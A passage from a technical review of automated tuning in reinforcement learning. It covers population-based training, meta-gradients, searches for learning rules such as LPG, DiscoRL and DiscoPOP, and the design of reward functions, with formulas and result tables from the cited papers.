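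The game also awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. The team gave each of 30 agents its own table of values for these events, and the inner loop trained each agent to maximise the resulting internal reward. The outer loop compared agents by their estimated chance of winning, not by their internal reward. A losing agent could copy a better agent's policy, settings and table of values. The procedure then changed each inherited number by 20 per cent with a probability of 5 per cent, and waited at least 1,000 games before changing that agent again.

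Early in the 450,000 training games, picking up the opponents' flag carried a large reward. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. The agents defended their home base more often over the same period.

In a tournament on maps neither side had seen, two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than two human players. Two professional game testers, who could talk to each other and practised for twelve hours, won 25 per cent of their games against a pair of agents on changing maps. Agents trained by playing against themselves with a hand-designed reward stopped improving before they reached the level of strong human players. These agents had different training opponents as well as a different reward, so the comparison does not show how much the evolved rewards contributed.

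### Fewer agents and shared experience

PBT's appetite for agents put it out of reach of many laboratories, and its random changes of 20 per cent explore a range slowly. Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts (2020), in *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits*, replaced the random changes with Bayesian optimisation. Their method, PB2, copies weights as PBT does. It then fits a statistical model to the improvement that each agent made during each stretch of training, with older results counting for less, and picks the new settings $x$ that maximise

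$$\mu(x)+\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted improvement, $\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty about that prediction, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the search favours settings with high uncertainty. The new values can lie anywhere in the permitted range, even far from the copied agent's values.

With four agents tuning PPO, PB2 beat PBT on three of four control tasks. On the fourth, a simple pendulum task, PBT scored 9 per cent higher. On BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, PB2 scored 276, random search 234 and PBT 223. PBT needed eight agents to reach 277, so PB2 saved about half the computation on this task. PB2 was also less sensitive to a badly chosen range. When the batch size could vary between 5,000 and 200,000, some agents spent a fifth of their experience on a single update, yet PB2 still scored 203 while PBT fell to −12.

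*Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (2022) extended the search to all the settings of PPO and to the shape of the neural network. An agent can't copy weights into a network of a different shape, so the method, BG-PBT, uses distillation, in which the new network learns to imitate the old one. Its tests used eight agents and a budget of 150 million steps. Searching over network shapes significantly improved BG-PBT's scores for a given budget, but this is not a measured saving in computation.

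In *Sample-Efficient Automated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Franke, Köhler and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce the amount of experience needed, which matters most when every step takes time on a real machine. In ordinary PBT, each agent learns only from its own experience. Their system, SEARL, stores the experience of all 20 agents in a shared memory from which every agent learns. Between training periods, it copies the better agents and then changes their weights, learning rates or networks, which start small and can grow.

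Franke's team tested SEARL on five simulated robots with TD3, an algorithm that, like SAC, can learn from experience that other policies collected. Random search and PBT each trained 20 agents for a million steps per agent, so each method used 20 million steps. SEARL used two million, twice as many as a single TD3 run. Its final scores matched or beat both alternatives on four of the five robots, but it did poorly on Reacher, a task with very short episodes.

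The step count includes all the steps used in the search, as Franke and colleagues recommend for all such comparisons. But each of the 20 agents still made about a million updates, as in the other two methods, so the tenfold reduction applies to experience and not to the work of training. Franke and colleagues also expect little reduction for algorithms such as PPO, which learn from fresh experience of their own policy.

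### Differentiating through the update

Meta-gradient methods don't need a population of agents. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) treated a setting $\eta$, such as the discount, as another quantity to adjust during training. The method repeats three steps.

First, it updates the policy's weights $\theta$ in the usual way on some experience $\tau$, with the current value of $\eta$:

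$$\theta' = \theta + f(\tau,\theta,\eta)$$

Next, it measures the updated policy on later experience $\tau'$ with an outer measure $J'$, which uses a fixed reference value $\eta'$ in place of $\eta$. Finally, it works out how the result would have changed if $\eta$ had been slightly different. The setting affects the result only through the updated weights, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dJ'}{d\eta}=\frac{dJ'}{d\theta'}\times\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta}$$

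The method then moves $\eta$ a small step in the direction that improves $J'$.

In an invented example, an agent has a single weight, $\theta$ = 0, and an update adds 0.1 × (1 + 4$\eta$) to it, where 1 is an immediate reward, 4 is a later one and $\eta$ is the discount. With $\eta$ = 0.5, the new weight $\theta'$ is 0.3. The outer measure is $J'$ = −($\theta'$ − 1)², which is highest at a weight of 1. Its slope at 0.3 is 1.4, and the new weight rises by 0.4 for each unit of $\eta$, so the meta-gradient is 1.4 × 0.4 = 0.56. With a step size of 0.1, the discount rises from 0.5 to 0.556, so later rewards count slightly more in the next update.

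Xu's team adjusted the discount and one related setting of IMPALA, a DeepMind algorithm that trains one policy on experience from many copies running in parallel. The agent set a new record on 57 Atari games for agents trained on 200 million frames. When the discount changes, the network that predicts returns may still be predicting them under the old one, so the team gave the network the current settings as an extra input.

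A person still has to choose $\eta'$. If the outer measure heavily discounts later rewards, the method will tune the agent to do well by that short-sighted standard.

*A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to every differentiable setting in IMPALA's training objective. Its agent, STAC, tunes the discount, the weights of the objective's three parts (including the entropy bonus), and two settings that control how the agent uses later predictions and slightly outdated experience. A larger version, STACX, adds two sets of outputs, each with its own settings, that are used only to help the shared network learn. STACX tunes 21 settings, compared with two in the 2018 work. The outer measure is IMPALA's ordinary objective with fixed settings, plus a penalty for changing the policy too much.

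STACX reached a median score of 364 per cent of human performance on the 57 games, compared with 243 per cent for IMPALA. Part of that gain comes from the extra outputs, which helped even when their settings stayed fixed. Zahavy and colleagues report no significant increase in computation, a large advantage over training 20 or 40 agents. They acknowledge that STACX has its own hyperparameters, including the starting values of the tuned settings and the learning rate for tuning them, but simple default values were enough.

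Meta-gradients can tune only settings that affect the update smoothly, so they cannot add a layer to the network or switch algorithms. PBT can make these changes, and its outer measure can be any score, including the number of games won.

### Quick gains and slow ones

The main objection to both families is that they judge a setting by what happens soon after a change. Lowering the learning rate often improves the score at once, because the agent stops overshooting and refines what it already does. Reducing exploration has a similar effect. An agent that keeps exploring may score worse for a hundred million steps before it finds a better way to run, and PBT may overwrite it long before then. The 2017 and 2018 papers by Jaderberg's teams call PBT greedy, and *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) warns that PBT can end with a lower score than a good schedule written by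 hand.

Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) measured the problem directly in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, which also proposes a remedy, MF-PBT. They tuned PPO's learning rate and entropy coefficient on five simulated robots with 32 agents. PBT copied and changed agents every million steps, while random search did neither. The table gives the best agent's typical score over seven repetitions, after 50 million and one billion steps.

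| Robot | Random, 50M | PBT, 50M | MF-PBT, 50M | Random, 1B | PBT, 1B | MF-PBT, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

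PBT was ahead of random search on three robots at 50 million steps but behind on four at a billion. On Walker2D it gained only 48 points in the last 950 million steps, while random search more than doubled its score. PB2 also fell behind random search in the long run, so choosing new settings more cleverly does not fix the problem.

Doulazmi and colleagues identify two causes. Learning rates and exploration can shrink round after round until no agent can leave the behaviour it has settled on, such as a Humanoid that runs on one leg. Repeated copying also fills the population with near-identical agents. To separate these causes, the team gave every agent the same fixed settings and let PBT copy only weights. This version still fell behind independent agents on some robots, which must be due to the copying. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying alone beat the independent agents, but PBT did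 worse once it could also change the settings. Where PBT did win, some of its advantage came from spreading lucky runs through the population, not from better settings.

The simplest remedy is to copy less often. Most of the slower versions of PBT tested beat random search, but the best interval differed from robot to robot. MF-PBT therefore divides the 32 agents into four groups that copy every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. Stronger agents from one group can also replace weak agents in another. A faster group takes both weights and settings from a slower one, but a slower group takes only weights from a faster one, so that learning rates that have shrunk too early do not spread to the slow groups. MF-PBT had the highest score in every row of the table, at both run lengths. Someone still has to choose its slowest interval to suit the length of the run.

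Other remedies have weaker evidence. The 2021 method, FIRE PBT, also divides the population, and favours settings under which a separate test agent improves fastest. It therefore relies on the speed of improvement to predict the final result. Doulazmi's team could not compare it with their own method because no public code existed. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) adds restarts, but its reinforcement learning tests lasted only 150 million steps. Doulazmi's team saw the largest gaps at a billion steps, so such tests could miss much of the problem.

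Meta-gradients usually look even less far ahead. According to *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), most methods that tune settings during a single run measure the policy after just one update, although several updates can work better. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) describes a longer version, which makes $K$ updates, measures the result, and differentiates back through all of them. A larger $K$ takes more memory and computation because the method has to keep track of every intermediate step. Even with $K$ = 10, the method judges a setting over only one ten-thousandth of a run of 100,000 updates. One-step versions remain in use, for example in *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

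### Populations of language models

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, applied PBT to training language models on tasks with automatic graders. They trained eight copies of a model in parallel and compared them with eight independent runs with the same computing budget, 2,112 GPU-hours in most of the tests. Their version, PBPT, copies weights less readily than the original. Only the weakest quarter of the models are eligible for changes. A model that trails the leader by a moderate margin gets new settings but keeps its weights, and only one that trails by a wide margin is overwritten. Models with different settings train at different speeds, so the system compares them after equal computing time.

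PBPT had the higher average score on all four benchmarks, two of reasoning and two of tool use. The results on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, show where PBPT improved. They are percentages of test puzzles answered correctly, averaged over the last fifth of training. "Best model" means the model that scored highest on the separate validation puzzles.

| Starting settings | Method | Average of eight | Best model |
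|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned by hand | Independent runs | 75.40 | 78.00 |
| Tuned by hand | PBPT | 77.59 | 78.12 |
| Deliberately poor | Independent runs | 40.87 | 45.86 |
| Deliberately poor | PBPT, copying only | 70.07 | 70.47 |
| Deliberately poor | PBPT | 76.40 | 76.74 |

Someone who has already tuned the settings and needs only one model gains just 0.12 percentage points from PBPT here. With poor starting settings, the gain is more than 30 points, most of which comes from copying alone. PBPT is therefore most valuable as protection against poor starting settings. It does not fully replace human preparation, because people still chose the range for each setting, and the poor starting values lay within those ranges.

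PBPT could also change how randomly a model chose its words during evaluation and, on the tool-use tasks, the maximum length of its messages. The independent runs kept these settings fixed, so some of PBPT's advantage may come from better evaluation settings rather than better training.

### A schedule that nobody chose

With fixed settings, a reviewer can read the configuration and ask why someone picked each value. But after a run with PBT or meta-gradients, the final values describe only the last stretch of training. In the Enigmata run, the learning rate rose and then fell, the number of answers sampled per puzzle tended to grow, and the population kept switching between two learning formulas. The best model's history moved back and forth between quite different kinds of settings.

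The reviewer also cannot reduce this history to one fixed set of settings, because the final settings do not record the series of copies and changes that the successful weights went through. Xu and colleagues combined the final settings of a PBPT population into one fixed configuration and used it to train eight new models on another benchmark. These models did better than models with the original hand-tuned settings but worse than PBPT. Jaderberg's team had found much the same with games in 2017.

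Repeating the run may not reproduce that series. Each copy depends on noisy scores and, when agents train at their own pace, on which agents have finished by then. The Enigmata validation set has 229 puzzles. With one answer per puzzle, a score of 77 per cent has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, which is more than the average gain over hand-tuned settings. A few lucky answers could therefore determine which model the others copy, and the rest of the run would differ. Xu's team compared one population with eight independent runs in each test. The eight models in a population share ancestors, so their similar scores are weak evidence of how much a second population would differ from the first.

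A reviewer can still reconstruct what happened if the system records every copy, every change of settings and the scores that led to them. PBPT stores the state and score of each model at each evaluation, and Doulazmi's team traced the ancestry of its best agents to plot their learning rates. For the capture-the-flag agents, the record would also have to include the rewards. An agent's final table of 13 values shows what it was last trained to pursue, but its weights were also shaped by the different tables under which its ancestors trained.

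## Discovering the learning rule itself, 2018 to 2026

Population-based training and meta-gradients adjust numbers inside a learning rule that people wrote. Since 2018 researchers have also searched for the rule itself, the formula that turns experience into changes of the policy. One of the simplest hand-made rules is

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The gradient is the direction of change in the weights $\theta$ that makes action $a$ more probable in situation $s$, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. $A$ is the *advantage*, the amount by which the action turned out better than expected. Tuning searches for a better $\alpha$, whereas a search over learning rules can replace $A$ with another quantity or replace the whole expression.

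The form in which a search stores candidate rules affects how it can improve them and whether a person can read the result. If the rule is a neural network, it takes in the agent's recent experience and outputs the changes to make. The outer loop can improve the network through many small adjustments, but the result is a long list of numbers that is hard for a person to read. If the rule is a formula or a piece of code, a person can read it, but the outer loop has to swap whole operations, and many swaps break the rule.

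### A rule learned on toy tasks

Evolved Policy Gradients (2018) stored its learning rule in a neural network and used it to train simulated robots. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) classes the method as domain-specific because it was tested only on tasks similar to those used in the search. Earlier methods also kept a component designed by people, the *value function*, which predicts the return. Oh's team at DeepMind wanted a general rule that would also determine what the agent should predict.

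Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) is a learning rule in the form of a recurrent network that works backwards through a stretch of experience. The agent it trains outputs action probabilities and a list of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. At each step, LPG receives the reward, the discount, whether the episode ended, the probability of the action taken, and the 30 numbers from before and after the action. It outputs a replacement for the advantage and a target towards which the agent should move its 30 numbers. LPG never receives the observations or actions themselves, so the same rule can train agents with quite different kinds of observations and actions.

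The outer loop adjusted the rule's weights with meta-gradients averaged over hundreds of agents, each using the current rule to learn one of 15 tiny tasks. In some tasks the agent collected objects on a grid, and in others it moved through a chain of states where the first action determined the reward at the end.

LPG beat A2C, a standard hand-made algorithm, on most of these tasks. It had also learned its own version of the value function. Oh's team trained a small network to recover the true expected return from the 30 numbers, and the network was almost as accurate as a standard method that predicts the return directly. The numbers also contained the expected returns under lower discount factors, which a single prediction cannot supply.

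Agents trained with LPG then exceeded human scores on 14 Atari games, although the search had included no similar tasks. LPG still scored lower than A2C on Atari overall, and someone had to choose the agent's learning rate by hand for each new task.

### Formulas found by evolution

Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched over formulas instead. They worked with variants of DQN. If $Q$ is its predicted return for an action, DQN minimises the square of the error

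$$\delta=Q(s,a)-\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\big]$$

The bracket contains the reward $r$ plus the discounted prediction for the best action in the next situation, taken from an older copy of the network. The Google team wrote such formulas as graphs of up to 20 operations, including addition, maximum and logarithm. The search kept 300 formulas. It repeatedly drew 25 at random, changed one operation in the best of them, trained agents with the new formula, and replaced the oldest of the 300 with it. A formula had to pass an easy test, balancing a pole on a cart, before it got any further training. About 70 per cent of the new formulas were equivalent to ones the program had already scored.

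The search started from random formulas and rediscovered DQN's formula when the training tasks were pole balancing and lunar landing. With pole balancing alone, it found the same formula without the discount.

Starting from DQN led to new formulas. The best known, DQNReg, adds a single term:

$$L=\delta^2+0.1\,Q(s,a)$$

The extra term lowers the predicted returns, which DQN tends to overestimate. People had already designed several remedies for this. DQNReg matched or beat DQN and an improved version of it on all the small tasks. On four Atari games it beat published scores, for example 65,516 against 39,544 for DQN on Road Runner. The Atari comparison is loose, because Co-Reyes and colleagues took the older scores from other papers and reported the scores of DQNReg's best snapshot.

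### A network turned back into a formula

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) limited the search to rules with a mathematical guarantee. These rules belong to a framework called Mirror Learning, which also includes PPO. Each update maximises the expected advantage minus a penalty, the *drift*, for changing the policy. The drift must never be negative, and its value and gradient must both be zero where the policy has not changed. Any rule that meets these conditions provably improves the policy at every update and converges to the best possible return. The proof assumes exact calculations, whereas real training works from samples.

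Lu and colleagues made the drift a small neural network with inputs built from the advantage $A$ and the ratio $r$ of an action's new probability to its old one. They designed the network to always meet the conditions, and started it close to PPO's drift. The outer loop used *evolution strategies*, making random changes to the network's weights, training simulated Ants with each version, and moving the weights towards the versions that ended with higher returns. The rule it found, Learnt Policy Optimisation, beat PPO on most of the other simulated robots too.

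The team then plotted the rule over its two quantities, picked out two features that recurred across searches, and wrote a drift that reproduces them:

$$f(r,A)=\begin{cases}\max\{0,\,(r-1)A-2\tanh((r-1)A/2)\} & A\ge 0\\[2pt]\max\{0,\,A\log r-0.6\tanh(A\log r/0.6)\} & A<0\end{cases}$$

This formula, Discovered Policy Optimisation, performed as well as the network. In the earlier example of an action with a probability of 10 per cent, PPO stopped rewarding changes below 8 or above 12 per cent. With an advantage of −1, the new formula rewards decreases down to about 5.6 per cent and pushes the probability back up if it falls further, so the agent keeps trying the action occasionally. With an advantage of +1, the incentive to raise the probability weakens but does not stop, and it still has 79 per cent of its initial strength when the probability has doubled. In tests on the Ant, agents trained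 with the new formula kept more randomness in their actions than PPO agents, without any entropy bonus.

A search that did not start from PPO did much worse, even though it ran for two days on 350 specialised chips instead of four GPUs. Lu and colleagues also warn that their rule may suit the particular PPO code they built it on.

### DiscoRL

The project page *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), which accompanies their paper in *Nature*, describes a far larger version of the 2020 idea. As with LPG, the agent makes extra predictions with no assigned meaning. The rule is a *meta-network* that takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for its action probabilities and predictions. The agent's update moves its outputs towards these targets.

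The search starts from a meta-network with random weights, so at first agents learn nothing useful from it. Hundreds of agents share this meta-network while playing different games in parallel. The program estimates how well the updated agents perform, calculates for each agent what change to the meta-network would have improved that performance, and adjusts the shared weights. Agents train for between 20 and 200 million steps before new ones replace them, so the rule has to work both early and late in training. After the search, the meta-network stays fixed, and anyone can use it to train new agents.

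The team first ran the search on 57 Atari games. The resulting rule, Disco57, scored 13.86 on those games, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an average that leaves out the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of results, on a scale where 1 is human performance. Disco57 scored higher than any earlier hand-designed rule, including MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans ahead with a learned model of the game. It also needed less running time than MuZero. But the search had optimised Disco57 on the same 57 games, which gave it an advantage.

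Performance on games outside the search is better evidence that a rule is general. Disco57 did well on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on the three-dimensional tasks of DeepMind Lab. The team then added both sets to the search and obtained a stronger rule, Disco103. Both rules also worked on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which neither search had used. Oh and colleagues describe the results as better than the state of the art on some benchmarks and competitive on others.

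Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that the search for Disco57 reached its best rule after about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in total. New agents in the published Atari tests train for 200 million steps, so the search used roughly as much experience as training three agents on every game. That is surprisingly little experience, but differentiating through an agent's updates takes far more computation than making them. The search for Disco103 ran on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips for 60 hours.

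Gaspard also tested Disco103 independently, with much smaller agents than DeepMind's and only four million steps each. The Atari agents received the game's memory, as 128 numbers, instead of the picture. The table gives mean returns over five agents. It includes Gaspard's own rule, which he discovered the same way as DiscoRL, but with 16 randomly generated games and 225 million steps.

| Task | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
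|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN, an algorithm more than ten years old, won on four of the six tasks. The test put the learned rules at some disadvantage, because their agents sampled actions from their policies while DQN always took the action with the highest estimated value. The scores also varied widely between agents. Still, Disco103's record on large agents with long training does not make it the best choice for a small agent with little experience.

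*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103 even further from its training conditions by giving the agent a partner that was also learning. In a cooperative cooking game, agents trained with MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO, scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. In a short navigation test, however, the partner's learning hid a slight decline in the Disco103 agent. The team's return rose by 1.07, but the agent did slightly worse than before when paired with its partner's original policy.

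### Language models as authors of rules

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had a language model write the candidates. They worked on preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. It often replaces reinforcement learning from human feedback, though strictly it is supervised learning, because the pairs are fixed in advance. The standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

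$$\log(1+e^{-x})$$

for each pair. Here $x$ measures how much more the model now favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, compared with a reference copy from before this training.

The researchers gave GPT-4 the code and scores of several known formulas and had it propose a new one. A program checked that the new code ran, used it to train a language model with 7 billion parameters, and tested the model on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks conversations out of 10. GPT-4 received the score before making its next proposal. The team tested about 100 formulas this way.

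The highest-scoring new formula got 7.978 on MT-Bench, against 7.888 for DPO. On a separate test, which counts how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's, it won 10.7 per cent of comparisons, against 11.2 for DPO. This is what one would expect if the highest of the 100 scores was partly luck. Lu and colleagues chose to promote another formula, DiscoPOP, which scored lower on MT-Bench (7.916) but did more consistently well on other tasks. It won 13.2 per cent of comparisons on the separate test, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. After a correction for answer length, it won 14.8 per cent, against 14.7 for a publicly released DPO model.

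The search that produced DiscoPOP (2024) ran directly on the kind of task the algorithm was meant for. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes an approach that takes less compute, in which the researchers searched over adjustable functions on simulated robots and then transferred the result to language models.

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) used GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus to evolve whole training procedures, written as programs. The language model either rewrote one component of a program or combined two programs that performed well and differed from each other. To keep it from reproducing textbook algorithms, the researchers prohibited standard mechanisms, including value functions that learn from their own later predictions, the core of DQN. Each candidate trained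 agents on five tasks with five seeds per task, and its score was the average of the best returns reached.

Only the searches with GPT-5.2 produced competitive rules. The two best both learn a model of the environment and plan a few steps ahead. In one, the policy then learns to imitate the plans. The researchers tuned the numbers inside both rules and compared them with PPO, A2C, DQN and SAC on ten tasks, five of them new. On three tasks, at least one evolved rule beat every hand-made algorithm, most clearly on Swimmer, where the better rule scored 248 and PPO 95. Both tied with the best on two easy tasks and lost on the other five, sometimes badly. On Walker2d, the better evolved rule scored 1,604 and SAC 4,595.

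These figures show the peak performance in each run, and agents often performed worse by the end. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that the rules recombine known mechanisms and contain no fundamentally new form of update.

### Costs, training tasks and small gains

The searches differ enormously in scale, and the units do not convert neatly.

| Rule | Form | Tasks used in the search | Size of the search |
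|---|---|---|---|
| LPG | network | 15 toy tasks | about 10 billion steps |
| DQNReg | formula | 3 grid worlds | 21,600 CPU-hours |
| Discovered Policy Optimisation | formula based on a network | Ant | 192 GPU-hours |
| Disco103 | network | 103 games | 122,880 TPU core-hours |
| DiscoPOP | code | one chat benchmark | about 100 training runs |
| Evolved planning rules | code | 5 control tasks | 1,200 GPU-hours per search |

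The search for a general rule can be worth the resources it uses, since people can reuse the rule without searching again. But none of these figures includes earlier failed attempts, and the search is worthwhile only if the rule suits the next user's task.

The rule a search discovers depends largely on the tasks used in the search. Searching on pole balancing alone produced a formula without a discount, and adding the chain tasks significantly improved LPG's results on Atari. Gaspard's 16 random games produced a rule that always beat the untrained one but lost to DQN on all six familiar tasks. Junhyuk Oh, Matteo Hessel and colleagues expected that, if this approach succeeded, researchers would stop designing algorithms by hand and start designing sets of training environments. People would then use their judgement to choose the tasks, and a bias in that choice could end up in the rule without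 anyone intending it.

The case for discovered learning rules is weakest on how much they improve on good hand-made ones, at least outside DiscoRL. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a severe lack of comparison between ways of learning a rule, so it is hard to say which kind of search gives the most for the compute it uses. For language models, there may also be less to discover than the number of named algorithms suggests, and the AI agents overseeing training runs in 2026 did not end up adopting new learning rules.

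Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give a mathematical reason to expect modest gains. They consider training in which a grader marks each answer right or wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. They show that several popular rules all increase the average of some function $h(p)$ over the questions:

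- REINFORCE, the oldest of these rules, increases $p$ itself.
- Rejection sampling, which trains the model only on its own correct answers, increases approximately $\log p$.
- GRPO increases approximately $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

All three functions rise with $p$, so a model that could answer every question with certainty would be the best solution under each of them. The rules differ in how strongly they push on easy and hard questions, which the slope of $h$ determines:

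| Chance of a correct answer | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 50 per cent | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99 per cent | 1 | 1 | 10 |

These weights can matter when a model cannot master everything or has little time to train. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of them and expect the best choice to vary by task. A search within this family would mostly choose a weighting. No weighting helps with a question that the model never answers correctly, because there is no correct answer to reinforce. This fits the ScaleRL experiments described earlier, in which most changes to a good recipe affected how fast the model learned more than how well it could eventually perform. The argument doesn't cover graded rewards, or rules like DiscoRL that also change what the agent predicts.

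### Reading a rule

Davis and Recht could do this analysis because the rules are short formulas. DQNReg's loss is also a short formula, so it can be analysed too. For a fixed target $Y$, the loss $(Q-Y)^2+0.1\,Q$ is lowest at $Q=Y-0.05$, so each prediction settles 0.05 below its target. The target contains the next prediction, which is also too low, and with a discount of 0.99 the shortfall can build up to 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5 points. This is negligible in a game with scores in the thousands, but larger than the whole return in a task whose only reward is one point at the end. The agent may still choose well, because the predictions for all its actions fall by similar amounts, but those predictions are not reliable forecasts of the return. Co-Reyes and colleagues observed that DQNReg's predictions stayed well below the true values.

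DiscoPOP can be checked in the same way. It blends DPO's formula with an exponential one:

$$(1-w)\log(1+e^{-x})+w\,e^{-x},\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x/\tau}}$$

With $\tau$ = 0.05, the loss rises from 0.79 to 0.88 as $x$ goes from −0.12 to 0.07, and falls everywhere else. Training starts with the model identical to its reference copy, where $x$ = 0 for every pair, so the loss at first pushes the model towards the answer that people rejected. Lu and colleagues noted the formula's unusual shape and still found that it performed well. But anyone planning to train a model on safety preferences with it would want to know about this initial push, and could not have learned of it from the benchmark scores.

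The evolved programs of 2026 are readable line by line, but they contain learned models and planning procedures, so it is much harder to prove anything about them as a whole.

People cannot do this kind of analysis on a rule stored in a network. Oh's 2020 team could not rule out that LPG's predictions would cycle or diverge on some task. They could only observe that predictions from two different starting points converged to almost the same values on the grids they tried. Researchers have found that DiscoRL's extra predictions carry information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the policy will be. This only partly describes what the rule tracks, and it does not show how the rule would respond to an unusual sequence of rewards. Every agent trained with the rule could inherit any systematic fault in that response.

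DeepMind has published Disco103's weights and code, so Gaspard, Luo and Li could test it. Translating it into a formula, as Lu's team did with their own network in 2022, would take much more work. Their network depended on only two quantities, so they could see all of its behaviour on one plot. The DiscoRL meta-network takes in whole stretches of experience, along with hundreds of predictions whose meaning was determined during the search.

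## Searching for the reward, 2010 to 2024

A learning rule turns rewards into changes to the policy, but somebody still has to supply the rewards. Rewarding only the final goal can leave an untrained agent with nothing to learn from, as it did in capture the flag.

In the invented 20-move game from earlier, an untrained agent that picks at random among the four options at each move completes one game in 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. If every right move earns a point, the agent earns its first point after four attempts on average and can start to improve. The designer still cares only about completed games, but the agent learns to complete them sooner when it is also rewarded for right moves. Researchers call this use of intermediate rewards *shaping*.

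### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of reward into a search problem. They separated the designer's measure of success, $F$, from the reward $r$ that the agent learns from, and defined the optimal reward as

$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h_{r,E})\big]$$

Here $E$ is an environment drawn at random from those the agent may face, and $h_{r,E}$ is everything that happens while the agent learns there from reward $r$. This is the nested problem from the start of the report with only the reward left to choose. In this version $F$ covers the agent's whole lifetime, so slow learning lowers the score.

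Their test was a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Eating removes hunger for one step, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 10 per cent per step. $F$ counts the steps without hunger. The reward could depend only on hunger and thirst, so it consisted of four numbers. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations, with lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and this one came out best:

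| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

$F$ does not include thirst. Yet every reward that beat the best reward ignoring thirst penalised a hungry agent for also being thirsty. The best penalty was small, at 0.04 points. Under some other rewards, agents spent far more time free of thirst but ate less.

The agents used Q-learning, a simple method that would eventually find the best policy for $F$ itself, but they did not have enough time to do so. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) argues that a well-designed reward can make up for an agent's limits. The best reward therefore depends on the agent as well as the goal, and a different learning algorithm may need a different reward.

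### How experts write rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The team then tested how well this works, using a version of the hunger and thirst task.

Booth's team first trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by hunger-free steps, then changed one setting and ranked them again. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.07 when the discount went from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed. When the team compared four algorithms on 107 rewards, agreement between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward, agents averaged 232,055 hunger-free steps using DDQN (an improved DQN) and 107 using A2C. The team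 chose this reward because the difference was extreme, so some of the gap was luck. In 30 new runs the gap shrank but was still large, at roughly 139,000 steps against 15,000.

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They tried about four rewards each. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain measure of one point per step without hunger, but 97 per cent of participants shaped the reward.

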